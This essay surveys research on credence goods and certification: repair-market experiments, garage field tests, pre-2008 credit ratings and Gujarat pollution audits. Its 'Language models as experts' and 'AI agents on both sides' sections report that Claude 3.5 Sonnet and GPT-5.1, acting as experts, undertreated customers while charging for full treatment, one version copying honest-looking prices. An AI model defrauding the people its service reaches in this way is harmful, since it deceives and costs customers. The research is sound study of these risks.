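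Early signs suggest that this demand goes to people whom other experts already trust. The communities around Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in Alpöge's AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced in November, after computer checks, according to News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026). Douglas and colleagues have received several other proofs about Yang–Mills theory and plan to recruit more experts, but can't promise to review every proof.

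Lean won't help with most papers at a conference such as ICLR, because they report experiments. A computer can rerun the researchers' code if they share it, but it can't establish from the paper that they reported every failed run or that their test measures what they say it does. Readers still depend on volunteer reviewers, who each handle about four papers, to check those things.

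## Laboratory and field tests of expert services

Certification is often itself a credence good, like car repairs and medical care, because a referee who skims a paper may send the editor as confident a report as one who checks every step. Economists have run experiments in laboratories and real garages to find out what keeps experts in such markets honest. More recently, they have put language models in the role of the expert.

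### Three kinds of fraud

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish three ways for a mechanic to cheat. Undertreatment is charging for a repair that doesn't fix the fault. Overtreatment is doing more work than the car needs. Overcharging is billing for work the mechanic didn't do, such as changing a filter. Overcharging only moves money from the customer to the mechanic, but fear of it can drive customers away until the market breaks down, as in Akerlof's model.

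An auditor can cheat in the same ways, by skipping checks, selling a long audit to a firm that needs a short one, or billing for hours nobody worked. Skipped checks are the most dangerous for people who rely on the certificate, because they let bad items pass.

### A repair market in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues turned this problem into a game for 936 students, who played 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four customers. Each customer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. The seller posts one price for a big treatment and another for a small one. If the customer accepts, the seller learns which problem it is, then decides which treatment to give and which price to charge.

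The big treatment costs the seller 6 points and cures either problem, while the small one costs 2 points and cures only a small problem. A customer whose problem is cured gains 10 points minus the price. If the treatment fails, the customer still pays the price and gains nothing. Anyone who doesn't trade gets 1.6 points.

A seller who cares only about money gives everyone the small treatment and charges for the big one. This cures half the customers, so it is worth 5 points on average. Prices are whole numbers, so customers who expect to be cheated will pay at most 3. The seller would then earn 1 point, less than the 1.6 points for not trading, so the market should collapse.

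The experiment tested two safeguards. Under liability, sellers had to cure the problem but could still overcharge. Under verifiability, customers could see which treatment they had received, so sellers had to charge the matching price but could still give the wrong treatment. In theory, verifiability works as well as liability, because sellers can set prices that remove their reason to cheat. A seller who charges 6 for the small treatment and 10 for the big one earns 4 points either way, and customers can work this out from the prices.

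In some groups, customers could also recognise sellers they had dealt with before (reputation) or choose among all four sellers (competition). In the table, undertreatment is the share of customers with a big problem who received the small treatment.

| Market | Customers who traded | Possible gains achieved | Undertreatment | Points per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 45% | 18% | 53% | 1.00 |
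| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | 1.06 |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 2.12 |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% | 0.75 |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% | 1.21 |
| Verifiability, reputation and competition | 93% | 46% | 36% | 2.59 |
| Liability and competition | 99% | 92% | Impossible | 4.56 |

Liability was the only measure that, on its own, left customers better off than if they had stayed out of the market. Sellers still overcharged in 75 per cent of the cases where they could, but this cost customers little because the two prices were usually close together.

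Verifiability failed because sellers rarely posted prices that should have kept them honest. They most often charged 6 for a small treatment and 8 for a big one. These prices split the gains equally if the seller is honest, but the seller earns 4 points from a small treatment and only 2 from a big one. Even sellers who made the same profit either way gave the big treatment to 40 per cent of customers with small problems. Dulleck and colleagues suspect that these sellers disliked unequal outcomes. At prices of 4 and 8, an honest small treatment earns the seller 2 points and the customer 6, while an unnecessary big one earns each of them 2. They conclude that asking a mechanic to put the old part in the boot, the advice discussed in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's earlier paper, doesn't solve the problem.

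Reputation attracted customers and reduced overcharging from 88 to 62 per cent, but it did not make sellers less likely to undertreat. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with experiments on experience goods by Steffen Huck and colleagues, in which buyers detected all cheating and reputation helped much more. In the repair game, a seller who always gives the small treatment still cures half of the customers. If half of all sellers do this and the rest are honest, a customer who has been cured once should put the chance that the seller is honest at two in three, and after two cures at only four in five.

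Competition cut the average price paid from 7.1 to 5.4 points but did not make sellers more honest. In a separate laboratory experiment, *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) found significantly more fraud when experts competed on price than when prices were fixed, even though the experts could build reputations. This finding fits Strausz's result that certifiers have less to lose when fees are low.

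In the market with no safeguards, about a quarter of sellers were honest, giving the right treatment in every round they traded.

### A Subaru with a loose battery cable

In a field test of auto repair garages, Henry Schneider loosened the battery cable of a used Subaru and drained some of its coolant. He told mechanics that the car sometimes didn't start and asked for a thorough inspection. According to the blog post *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), only 27 of 40 garages told him about the cable and 11 mentioned the low coolant, which can ruin an engine.

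In *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services* (Schneider, 2012), the undercover customers posed either as one-off visitors or as people who might come back. Undertreatment and overtreatment were widespread, and the prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve the service. The test could have missed a moderate improvement. With 20 visits of each kind, for example, the share of garages that found the cable would have had to differ by about 30 percentage points to be statistically significant.

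A mechanic who misses a loose cable may be careless rather than dishonest. *Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships* (Jackson and Schneider, 2013) studied a repair firm that gave its mechanics detailed checklists and monitored their use. Revenue was 20 per cent higher during the experiment, which suggests that mechanics had been overlooking faults, although some of the extra work may have been unnecessary. The distinction between carelessness and dishonesty matters little to someone relying on an inspection, since either can lead an inspector to pass a dangerous car.

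### Language models as experts

Alexander Erlei ran the repair game online for *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, with competing experts and no repeat business. The experts were people in some markets, while in others Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the decisions, with instructions to maximise the earnings of the person it represented.

Without safeguards, 66 per cent of customers went to a human expert, but only 44 to 50 per cent went to the model, depending on what example data it had received. Their caution was justified, because the model gave every customer the small treatment and charged for the big one, while no more than a fifth of human experts overcharged. Compared with human experts, the version without example data earned each group of four experts 1.2 points more and left their four customers 4.5 points worse off.

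Under liability, customers trusted the model as much as they trusted people. But its prices were higher, so experts gained 6.6 points and customers lost 3.3.

One version of the model received records of 300 customers' choices in the human markets. Under verifiability, it then posted prices of 4 and 8, which signal honesty because they earn the expert the same profit from either treatment. Customers chose this version as often as they chose human experts, but it still gave all of them the small treatment. An impostor might likewise copy a certifier's badge without providing honest service.

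In a further experiment, human experts could delegate their decisions to the model, and most did. More delegated when they could choose the model's objective, such as maximising their own income or the combined income of expert and customer. A small majority of those who delegated chose an objective that took the customer into account. The table shows average earnings without liability or verifiability, including those of experts who made their own decisions.

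| Model's objective | Visible to customers? | Points per customer | Points per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert | No | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always the expert's own income | Yes | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always the expert's own income | No | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When experts chose the objective and customers could see it, the share of customers who picked a selfish model fell from 53 to 11 per cent, and the share who picked a model that maximised combined income rose from 20 to 58 per cent. Disclosure rewarded considerate experts, but experts as a group earned most when every model was selfish and customers couldn't see the objective.

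The disclosures were reliable because the experimenter made them. In a real market, a selfish expert could claim to use a considerate model, and Erlei expects customers to dismiss such claims unless regulation makes them credible. Someone would have to check the model's instructions, so disclosure would create work for a certifier. The experts also didn't know that customers might see their choice of objective. If they had, more might have chosen a considerate one just to attract business.

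### AI agents on both sides

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) followed this up with simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both experts and customers. Over 16 rounds, falling prices drew in most of the AI customers, but cheating persisted. When competition was the only safeguard, AI experts given no objective undertreated nearly every customer with a big problem, while the students in 2011 undertreated 73 per cent. Telling the AI experts to maximise combined income cut their rate to 6 per cent.

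Reputation had no consistent effect. When AI experts were instructed to maximise their own income, letting customers recognise them reduced the customers' total earnings from 160 points to 55, below the 102 they would have earned by staying out. When the experts had no stated objective, letting customers recognise them raised those earnings from 103 to 184. Erlei and Meub explain that the AI customers responded mainly to low prices and didn't work out which prices gave experts a reason to cheat. Each version had only 15 simulated markets, all using the same model, and newer models may do better. But a buyer who uses an AI agent to hire an auditor can't assume that the agent will punish careless work.

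### Patients who consult a chatbot first

AI can also give customers a second opinion. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026) randomly offered patients a chatbot before they saw the doctor, in a trial covering more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital. Only 17 per cent of those offered the chatbot used it, but across the whole group offered it, the share of visits ending in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87 per cent, and the share including a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23 per cent.

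Prescriptions fell most among doctors who had prescribed most heavily, which would fit a reduction in overtreatment, but Chen and colleagues could not establish whether the prescriptions doctors no longer wrote would have been unnecessary. The chatbot was itself biased, attaching warnings to 88 per cent of its mentions of antibiotics but recommending tests without reservation 95 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability, since a company may be sued over a harmful drug recommendation but doesn't pay for an unnecessary test.

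### From experts to certifiers

The experiments suggest that certifiers' reputations offer buyers limited protection. In the repair game, reputation alone didn't reduce undertreatment, even though customers learned after every round whether their problem had been cured. People who rely on a security certificate rarely get such prompt or clear feedback. Publishing a list of the tests performed is a form of verifiability, and verifiability by itself did little in the laboratory. Such a list helps only readers who know which tests the product needed.

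Reputation may be even less useful when sellers pay for certification, because the repeat customer is the party being inspected. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* found that drivers in California were 30 per cent more likely to return to an emissions inspector who had passed their car than to one who had failed it. An inspector can therefore build a good reputation among car owners by being lenient, which exposes the public to more pollution.

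The case for liability is stronger, but the laboratory version was unusually strict because the rules made undertreatment impossible. Outside the laboratory, courts enforce liability, and they need proof that the expert failed. Dulleck and colleagues point out that the outcome may also depend on the customer's behaviour. For example, a firm might weaken its own security the day after an audit. The threat of a lawsuit can also distort the service, as it seems to have done with the chatbot.

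A certifier's ability to pay also limits its liability, a point that *Three Ceilings* (2026) traces to legal scholarship from the 1980s. Suppose that skipping checks saves an auditor $30,000 but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 million loss to buyers. If the auditor had to pay the full loss, skipping the checks would cost it $100,000 on average, so it would do them. If it has only $10 million, skipping them costs it $10,000 on average, which is less than it saves. Large reserves or compulsory insurance could restore the incentive, if the insurer checks the auditor's work or charges careless auditors more.

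The stakes in the laboratory were much smaller than those auditors face. Giving the small treatment instead of the big one saved a student 4 points, or one euro, and participants earned about 14 euros on average for an hour and a half. Someone who wouldn't cheat for a euro might do so for a million, so the share of honest sellers is weak evidence of how honest auditors are. An established audit firm also has far more future business to lose than a student with a few rounds left. The comparison between safeguards is more informative because the stakes were the same in every version, and Schneider's visits to garages provide some supporting evidence from a real market. But none of the laboratory games included a certifier whose client wanted a favourable result, or a second expert who re-examined the work.

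## Credit ratings of mortgage securities

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA at the top down to "junk". Unlike the customers in the repair game, their clients are usually bond issuers, who want a favourable result. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave AAA grades to tens of thousands of securities built from home loans. Few buyers could assess these securities themselves, and the agencies later downgraded most of them.

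Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the credit rating business. By some accounts they issued about 98 per cent of all ratings, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 US Senate subcommittee report.

### From risky mortgages to AAA securities

To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank buys several thousand home loans and sells investors claims on the borrowers' payments, divided into slices called tranches. Payments go to the top tranche first, and losses fall on the bottom tranche first. If the lower tranches make up 20 per cent of the pool, investors in the top one lose nothing until the pool has lost more than 20 per cent. The top tranche would still pay in full if half of the borrowers defaulted, as long as selling their houses recovered at least 60 per cent of what they owed. Risky loans can therefore support a safe security if someone has estimated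 the losses correctly.

In August 2006, Goldman Sachs issued a security backed by $338 million of second mortgages to borrowers with poor credit. Second mortgages are especially risky because another lender has first claim on the house. Moody's and S&P still rated the safest $165 million AAA. Eight months later, Moody's warned that it might downgrade that portion, The New York Times (2008) reported.

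The lower tranches were hard to sell, so banks repackaged them. They pooled tranches rated mostly around BBB, the lowest grade above junk, from many mortgage securities, and sliced the pool into the tranches of a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). The agencies rated about 80 per cent of these new tranches AAA, according to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official US report on the crisis. Between 2003 and 2007, banks issued nearly $700 billion of CDOs that contained mortgage securities.

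The agencies reasoned that if one BBB tranche failed, the others probably wouldn't. Suppose a CDO holds 100 such tranches, each with a 5 per cent chance of becoming worthless, and its AAA investors lose money only if more than 20 fail. The chance of that is about one in 50 million if the failures are independent, but one in 20 if a national fall in house prices would make all 100 fail together.

BBB tranches were especially likely to fail together because they were thin. A tranche that absorbs losses between 5 and 8 per cent of its pool is untouched if the pool loses 4 per cent and worthless if it loses 8. A moderate nationwide rise in defaults could therefore wipe out BBB tranches everywhere.

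### Buyers who needed the grade

Some investors relied on ratings because doing their own analysis was expensive. Wing Chau, who ran two firms that managed CDOs, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the ratings' stability and consistency had lulled him and many investors into feeling comfortable. Chau selected assets for a living, so even professional buyers had largely relied on the agencies to judge quality.

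Other investors needed the grade whether or not they believed it. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to designate agencies whose ratings counted under its rules. Other regulators adopted the designation, and many pension funds set minimum ratings. Few new agencies obtained the designation, so the rules also protected the existing ones from competition.

Under bank capital rules, a rating could be valuable without being accurate. A bank must fund part of its assets with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. From the early 2000s, a US bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA securities made from such loans. On a $100 million holding, the AAA rating cut the required capital by $2.4 million, even if the bank thought the rating too generous.

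Cole and Cooley argue in *Rating Agencies* that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than the issuer-pays arrangement did. In their model, an agency's concern for its reputation keeps its ratings sound even when issuers pay. Their argument is also a problem for buyer-pays certification, because a bank that wants to hold less capital would choose a lenient agency. Regulation explains why investors wanted AAA securities, but it doesn't fully explain why the agencies chose to give so many securities that rating.

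### Thirty AAA ratings a day

Moody's gave its top grade to 42,625 mortgage securities from 2000 to 2007. In 2006 alone it gave that grade 9,029 times, or more than 30 times each working day, the chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission said at a 2010 hearing covered in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. Only four American corporations had the same grade at the time of the hearing.

The three agencies' combined revenue rose from $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, according to figures presented at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. Moody's profits quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, and for five years in a row it had the highest profit margin of any company in the S&P 500. Much of the money from the flood of mortgage securities went to profit instead of more careful checking, though Moody's could have afforded many more analysts. Gary Witt, a former managing director,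 later said that he hadn't thought Moody's CDO ratings were wrong in 2005, but that the firm was putting far too few resources into getting them right.

Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the $869 billion of mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put under review more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

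A downgrade is the agency's new opinion, so it is an imperfect measure of how many bad securities the agency had passed. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018) instead added up what investors in mortgage securities lost. By the end of 2013, the AAA tranches had lost 2.3 per cent on average, and the subprime ones had lost less. These losses are far too high for a grade that should mean almost no risk, but they are much smaller than one would expect from the downgrades.

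CDOs were the hardest of these products to check, and they did far worse, so their ratings were the least reliable. Larry Cordell, Yilin Huang and Meredith Williams (2012) examined 727 CDOs built from mortgage and other asset-backed securities, worth $641 billion at issue. They estimated that the CDOs would lose $420 billion, or 65 per cent, and that most of the loss would fall on AAA tranches.

### Why complexity makes shopping pay

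Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s without such a collapse, so issuer-pays can't be the whole explanation. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) suggest that growing complexity exposed a latent problem. In their model, every agency gives an honest and unbiased estimate, but the issuer can shop for the best rating. Agencies nearly agree on a simple asset, so the issuer gains little by shopping, but their estimates of a complex asset differ more, and the highest is usually too high.

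A hypothetical example shows when shopping for ratings becomes profitable. A bank has a pool of loans worth $500 million. Each agency estimates the share that deserves an AAA grade, and its estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the bank asks two agencies, at least one estimate will be too high three times out of four. Suppose that an AAA grade raises the price of the part of the pool that receives it by 2 per cent, and that approaching a second agency costs $200,000.

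| | Simple loans | Complex loans |
|---|---|---|
| Error of each agency | 1 percentage point | 10 percentage points |
| Average overstatement in the better of two ratings | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| Extra amount sold as AAA | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| Bank's average gain from shopping | $50,000 | $500,000 |

The bank shops only when the loans are complex, and investors then get an inflated rating even though neither agency has cheated. The inflation would do little harm if investors knew about it and subtracted 5 points, but they usually couldn't see which agencies a bank had approached. A president of Moody's ratings business acknowledged that a lot of shopping went on and that the market didn't know which agencies had seen a deal but weren't hired to rate it.

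### When reputation stops working

The agencies argued that they would never risk their reputations for a few fees. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, found that this argument holds only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products.

Suppose an agency earns $100 million a year from rating ordinary bonds. Inflating its ratings of complex products for one year would triple its income from those products that year. It would also carry a one in four chance of getting caught and losing all future business, which is worth four years' total income, so the expected cost is one year's total income. If complex products normally bring in $50 million a year, inflating ratings gains $100 million at an expected cost of $150 million, and the agency stays honest. If they normally bring in $300 million, the gain is $600 million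 and the expected cost is $400 million, so the agency profits by inflating its ratings.

In Strausz's model, more business makes a certifier more honest because the size of a bribe stays fixed. But with mortgage securities, the temptation to be dishonest grows with the business. Structured products, which include mortgage securities and CDOs, made up about 43 per cent of Moody's revenue in 2006.

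Mathis and colleagues' model also predicts that an agency with a very good reputation always inflates its ratings once complex products are a major source of its income. An agency can profit from a false rating only if investors trust it, so it first builds trust through accurate ratings and then exploits that trust. As evidence, they found that the share of subprime securities rated AAA had risen over eight years, other things being equal. The rise fits their model, but it would also fit agencies honestly becoming more confident in house prices.

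### Trusting investors in a boom

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market in which issuers see a proposed rating first and pay the agency only if they decide to publish it. Nobody pays to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns a fee only for good ones. Sophisticated investors, such as hedge funds, understand this conflict of interest. Trusting investors take ratings at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and their pay depends little on the results.

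Suppose a bank can sell an unrated security to all investors for $12 million. With a top rating, it can charge more and sell each trusting investor twice as much, earning $20 million if every investor is trusting. Sophisticated investors know that the agency rates everything highly and refuse to pay the higher price. If 70 per cent of investors are trusting, the bank gets $14 million, so it will pay at most $2 million for the rating. If 90 per cent are trusting, it gets $18 million and will pay up to $6 million. An agency that expects to lose $4 million in future business by inflating ratings will therefore do so when 90 per cent of investors are trusting, but not when 70 per cent are.

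A boom makes inflating ratings more attractive to agencies. More investors stop checking for themselves, and fewer securities default, so an agency is less likely to get caught. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* adds that accurate ratings also become more expensive to produce, because other employers are bidding for skilled analysts.

Bolton and colleagues also found that an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for a client that brings it a lot of business. In a sample of subprime deals that the SEC examined, 12 banks accounted for 80 per cent of the mortgage securities and 11 for 92 per cent of the CDOs. An agency that lost one of these banks over a strict rating would have lost a lot of revenue.

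### Did agencies bend their ratings?

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the ratings of 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 with the output of a leading agency's model. The agency often approved a larger AAA tranche than its model supported. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the average excess at 12.1 per cent.

The analysts' adjustments were hard to explain by good reasons for overruling the model, such as knowing that a CDO's manager was unusually skilled. They were largest for the CDOs to which the model gave the smallest AAA tranches, and the CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Adjustments based on useful knowledge should have made the ratings more accurate. Griffin and Tang also found that, before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of the CDOs rated AAA met only the agency's default standard for AA,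 a lower grade.

The evidence on ratings shopping is mixed. If issuers hide bad ratings, a tranche with only one rating should be suspect, because another agency may have rated it lower. *The Credit Rating Crisis*, by Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz, examined CDOs backed by mortgage and similar securities. According to a summary by Ichimura (2009), it found that tranches with a single rating, especially from S&P, were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008 and had more severe downgrades.

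*Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. It also found that agencies adjusted their results upwards when their competitor used more lenient assumptions, which it calls catering. An investor who saw two AAA ratings might have thought that two independent experts agreed, when one had adjusted its results towards the other's to keep the client.

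The two studies used different samples and outcomes, and both shopping and catering could have occurred. Forcing issuers to publish every rating they request would expose shopping but not catering, because under catering all the published ratings would be favourable.

### More competition, paid by issuers or investors

If catering is a problem, a new rival may make ratings worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn tested this in *Reputation and competition* by comparing industries where competition from Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly. Overall, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from roughly one in ten in the late 1990s to about one in three a decade later. As Fitch's share rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Those ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting default.

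Fitch may have grown in industries that were changing for other reasons. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang (2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. This weakens the case that competition inflated corporate ratings.

Han Xia (2014) studied a different kind of entrant, Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors who subscribed to its ratings. Xia compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. Afterwards, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in the company's credit risk, and its rating changes gave investors more information. Egan-Jones may have chosen companies that were already attracting attention, which could have made S&P more careful. But the result fits the theory of back-checks, since a second opinion from someone the issuer didn't pay made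 S&P's mistakes easier to see.

Xia's evidence comes from companies that publish accounts and whose bonds investors already follow. A subscriber-funded agency would have found a CDO harder to check, because it might contain pieces of a hundred other securities, each backed by thousands of loans.

### An honest mistake?

The agencies' main defence was that they had made the same modelling error as almost everyone else. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that the firm's historical data and assumptions had significantly underestimated what happened. The banks' own losses support this defence. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept large amounts of top-rated CDO tranches. By October 2008, Citigroup had written off $34.1 billion on CDOs and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion. If these banks had known that the ratings they paid for were worthless, they probably would not have kept so many of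 the securities.

The size of the CDO losses also suggests that a bad model, which assumed that BBB tranches would not fail together, did more damage than the adjustments that Griffin and Tang found. Without those adjustments, the AAA tranches would have been somewhat smaller, but they would still have lost heavily in CDOs that lost 65 per cent on average.

Some of the errors were not honest mistakes, since a flaw in a model doesn't explain why an agency overruled the model in its clients' favour. At one large agency, the team that monitored CDOs after they were issued used stricter assumptions than the team that rated new ones. Under the monitoring team's procedures, 19.7 per cent of CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the key criteria. The agency therefore had its own check on its ratings, but seems to have ignored the warnings.

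*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that analysts at Moody's and S&P also knew lending standards were slipping. According to Truthout, the subcommittee found that managers had threatened to fire analysts who lost lucrative business. In 2007 a Moody's managing director wrote that the errors made the firm look incompetent or as if it had sold its soul for revenue, or a bit of both.

The trouble extended beyond home loans to other complex products, although Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, argued in 2010 that the poor ratings were confined to housing. Between 2000 and 2008, Moody's also rated at least 103 CDOs, worth $55 billion, that pooled securities issued by small banks, insurers and property trusts. Truthout reported that many of these securities had become virtually worthless. This only partly rebuts McDaniel's claim, because many small banks failed on property loans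 in the same slump.

The most plausible explanation combines error and incentives. The agencies probably believed that a national housing collapse was very unlikely, and correcting that belief would have lost them business. A certifier in that position can keep approving bad products for years without anyone deciding to lie.

### Why the agencies survived

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and required agencies to disclose more about their methods and past accuracy. But it did little to change who pays for ratings (Insurance Journal, 2011). The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to new structured securities, much like the "platform-pays" system that Mathis and colleagues recommended, but the final law replaced this with a study. *Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel, 2020) reports that the SEC was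 still holding meetings about other ways to pay agencies in 2019 and 2020. It defends the issuer-pays model on the grounds that it is transparent and that agencies are disciplined by the need to protect their reputations.

A 2008 agreement between New York State and the three agencies had made a more limited change by having issuers pay fees in advance, whatever the rating. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop for the best one unless they must disclose them all. An agency paid regardless of the rating may also put less effort into its analysis. Outside the model, an issuer that dislikes a rating can take its next deal to another agency.

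Congress tried to make rating agencies liable for their ratings, but the attempt failed within days. The Dodd-Frank Act removed an exemption that had protected agencies from liability for ratings quoted in a prospectus, the document that describes a security to investors. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules still required the quotations for many asset-backed securities, so new public issues stopped, and in July 2010 the SEC waived the requirement. Lawsuits later had more effect. S&P agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in 2015, and Moody's $864 million in 2017, to settle claims by the US government and states over their pre-crisis ratings.

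Moody's revenue fell from about $2.3 billion in 2007 to $1.8 billion in 2008, but in 2024 its ratings business alone brought in $3.8 billion. SEC figures show that the three largest agencies still accounted for about 95 per cent of outstanding ratings in the early 2020s, though newer firms had gained a larger share of ratings for structured products.

One reason is that all three had failed together, so an investor who lost faith in Moody's had little reason to prefer S&P. The agencies' corporate ratings had held up better, and many investment mandates and bond indices still referred to the agencies by name. New agencies also struggle to prove themselves. In *Reputation as an Entry Barrier in the Credit Rating Industry*, Jeon and Lovo (2012) model an entrant that may be more accurate than the established agency. Nobody knows at first whether it is, and it has to earn enough to survive while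 it builds a record. Investors can judge that record only by watching which borrowers default, which may take years. Egan-Jones, whose practice of charging investors had seemed to improve S&P's work, later took payment from issuers as well.

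## Pollution audits in Gujarat and vehicle tests in New York

Pollution audits are easier to check than credit ratings, because a second inspector can sample the same chimney a few days later and compare the readings. The credit rating agencies could blame their errors on a housing collapse that almost nobody had expected, and nobody knows how they would have graded the same securities if someone other than the issuer had chosen and paid them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed who chose and paid the auditors at some factories, and used second inspections to compare how often auditors filed false reports under the old and new rules.

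### Auditors picked by the factory

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered the state's more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and sample the waste water and chimney gases. The safeguards were strong on paper. An audit firm could serve the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed a false report.

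In practice, officials, auditors and factories all considered the reports unreliable, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues explain in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study. At the prices factories paid, some auditors can't have taken all the samples. The board barely read the reports because it didn't trust them.

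The experiment covered all 473 small and medium-sized factories that the researchers identified as subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers put a random half of them under new rules. Each of these factories had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees regardless of the findings, enough to cover costs and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.

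In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Towards the end of that year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of factories that still chose their own auditors, without warning those auditors.

### Readings just below the limit

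The clearest evidence of false reporting came from particulates, the dust and droplets in chimney gas. Auditors hired by the factories reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit, but the figure in the back-checks was 59 per cent. The auditors therefore passed at least 88 per cent of the offenders.

These auditors also reported 73 per cent of factories as being between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range. Factories aiming for that range to save money on cleaning equipment therefore cannot explain most of the reports. Some factories were far cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because writing down a plausible number was cheaper than measuring a very low one.

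| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: readings within the limit, auditors' figure minus back-checkers' | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a factory it had been assigned than at one that had hired it. So even if better auditors volunteered for the new scheme, that can't explain the result.

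About a fifth of the factories in each group filed no audit in either year. Duflo and colleagues suspect that some especially dirty factories stayed out of the old audit system.

### Cleaner water from the worst polluters

About six months after the last audits, the researchers sent teams to measure pollution at all the factories, including those that had filed no report. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the drop at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

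Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Some of the difference between the groups also comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings shrinks the difference to 0.11 standard deviations.

The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution of less than one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's electricity or water in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. When they found more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent of cases. Honest audits therefore gave the worst offenders a strong reason to clean up, but factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from them.

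### Which change mattered

The researchers tested the changes as a package because 473 factories were too few to test each change separately. They argue that most of the parts would do little on their own. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would keep winning clients despite the back-checks. Without back-checks, auditors could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the factory. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, they could not afford to take the samples.

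The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, which helps separate its effect from theirs. During the first year, assigned auditors reported less pollution each season, probably because factories were cleaning up. When the bonus began, the pollution they reported rose 0.26 standard deviations above this trend, while reports under the old rules stayed flat. That suggests the bonus made auditors more accurate. But the researchers had also scored each auditor's first-year readings to show how the bonus would work, so part of the rise may have happened because auditors realised that someone was comparing the numbers.

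Back-checks also seem to have improved accuracy on their own. Late in the experiment, audit firms became more accurate at factories under the old rules after a back-checker had visited one of their clients.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per factory, including pollution-control equipment, and produced benefits worth $7,300. They caution that two years may be too short to reveal problems such as back-checkers colluding with auditors.

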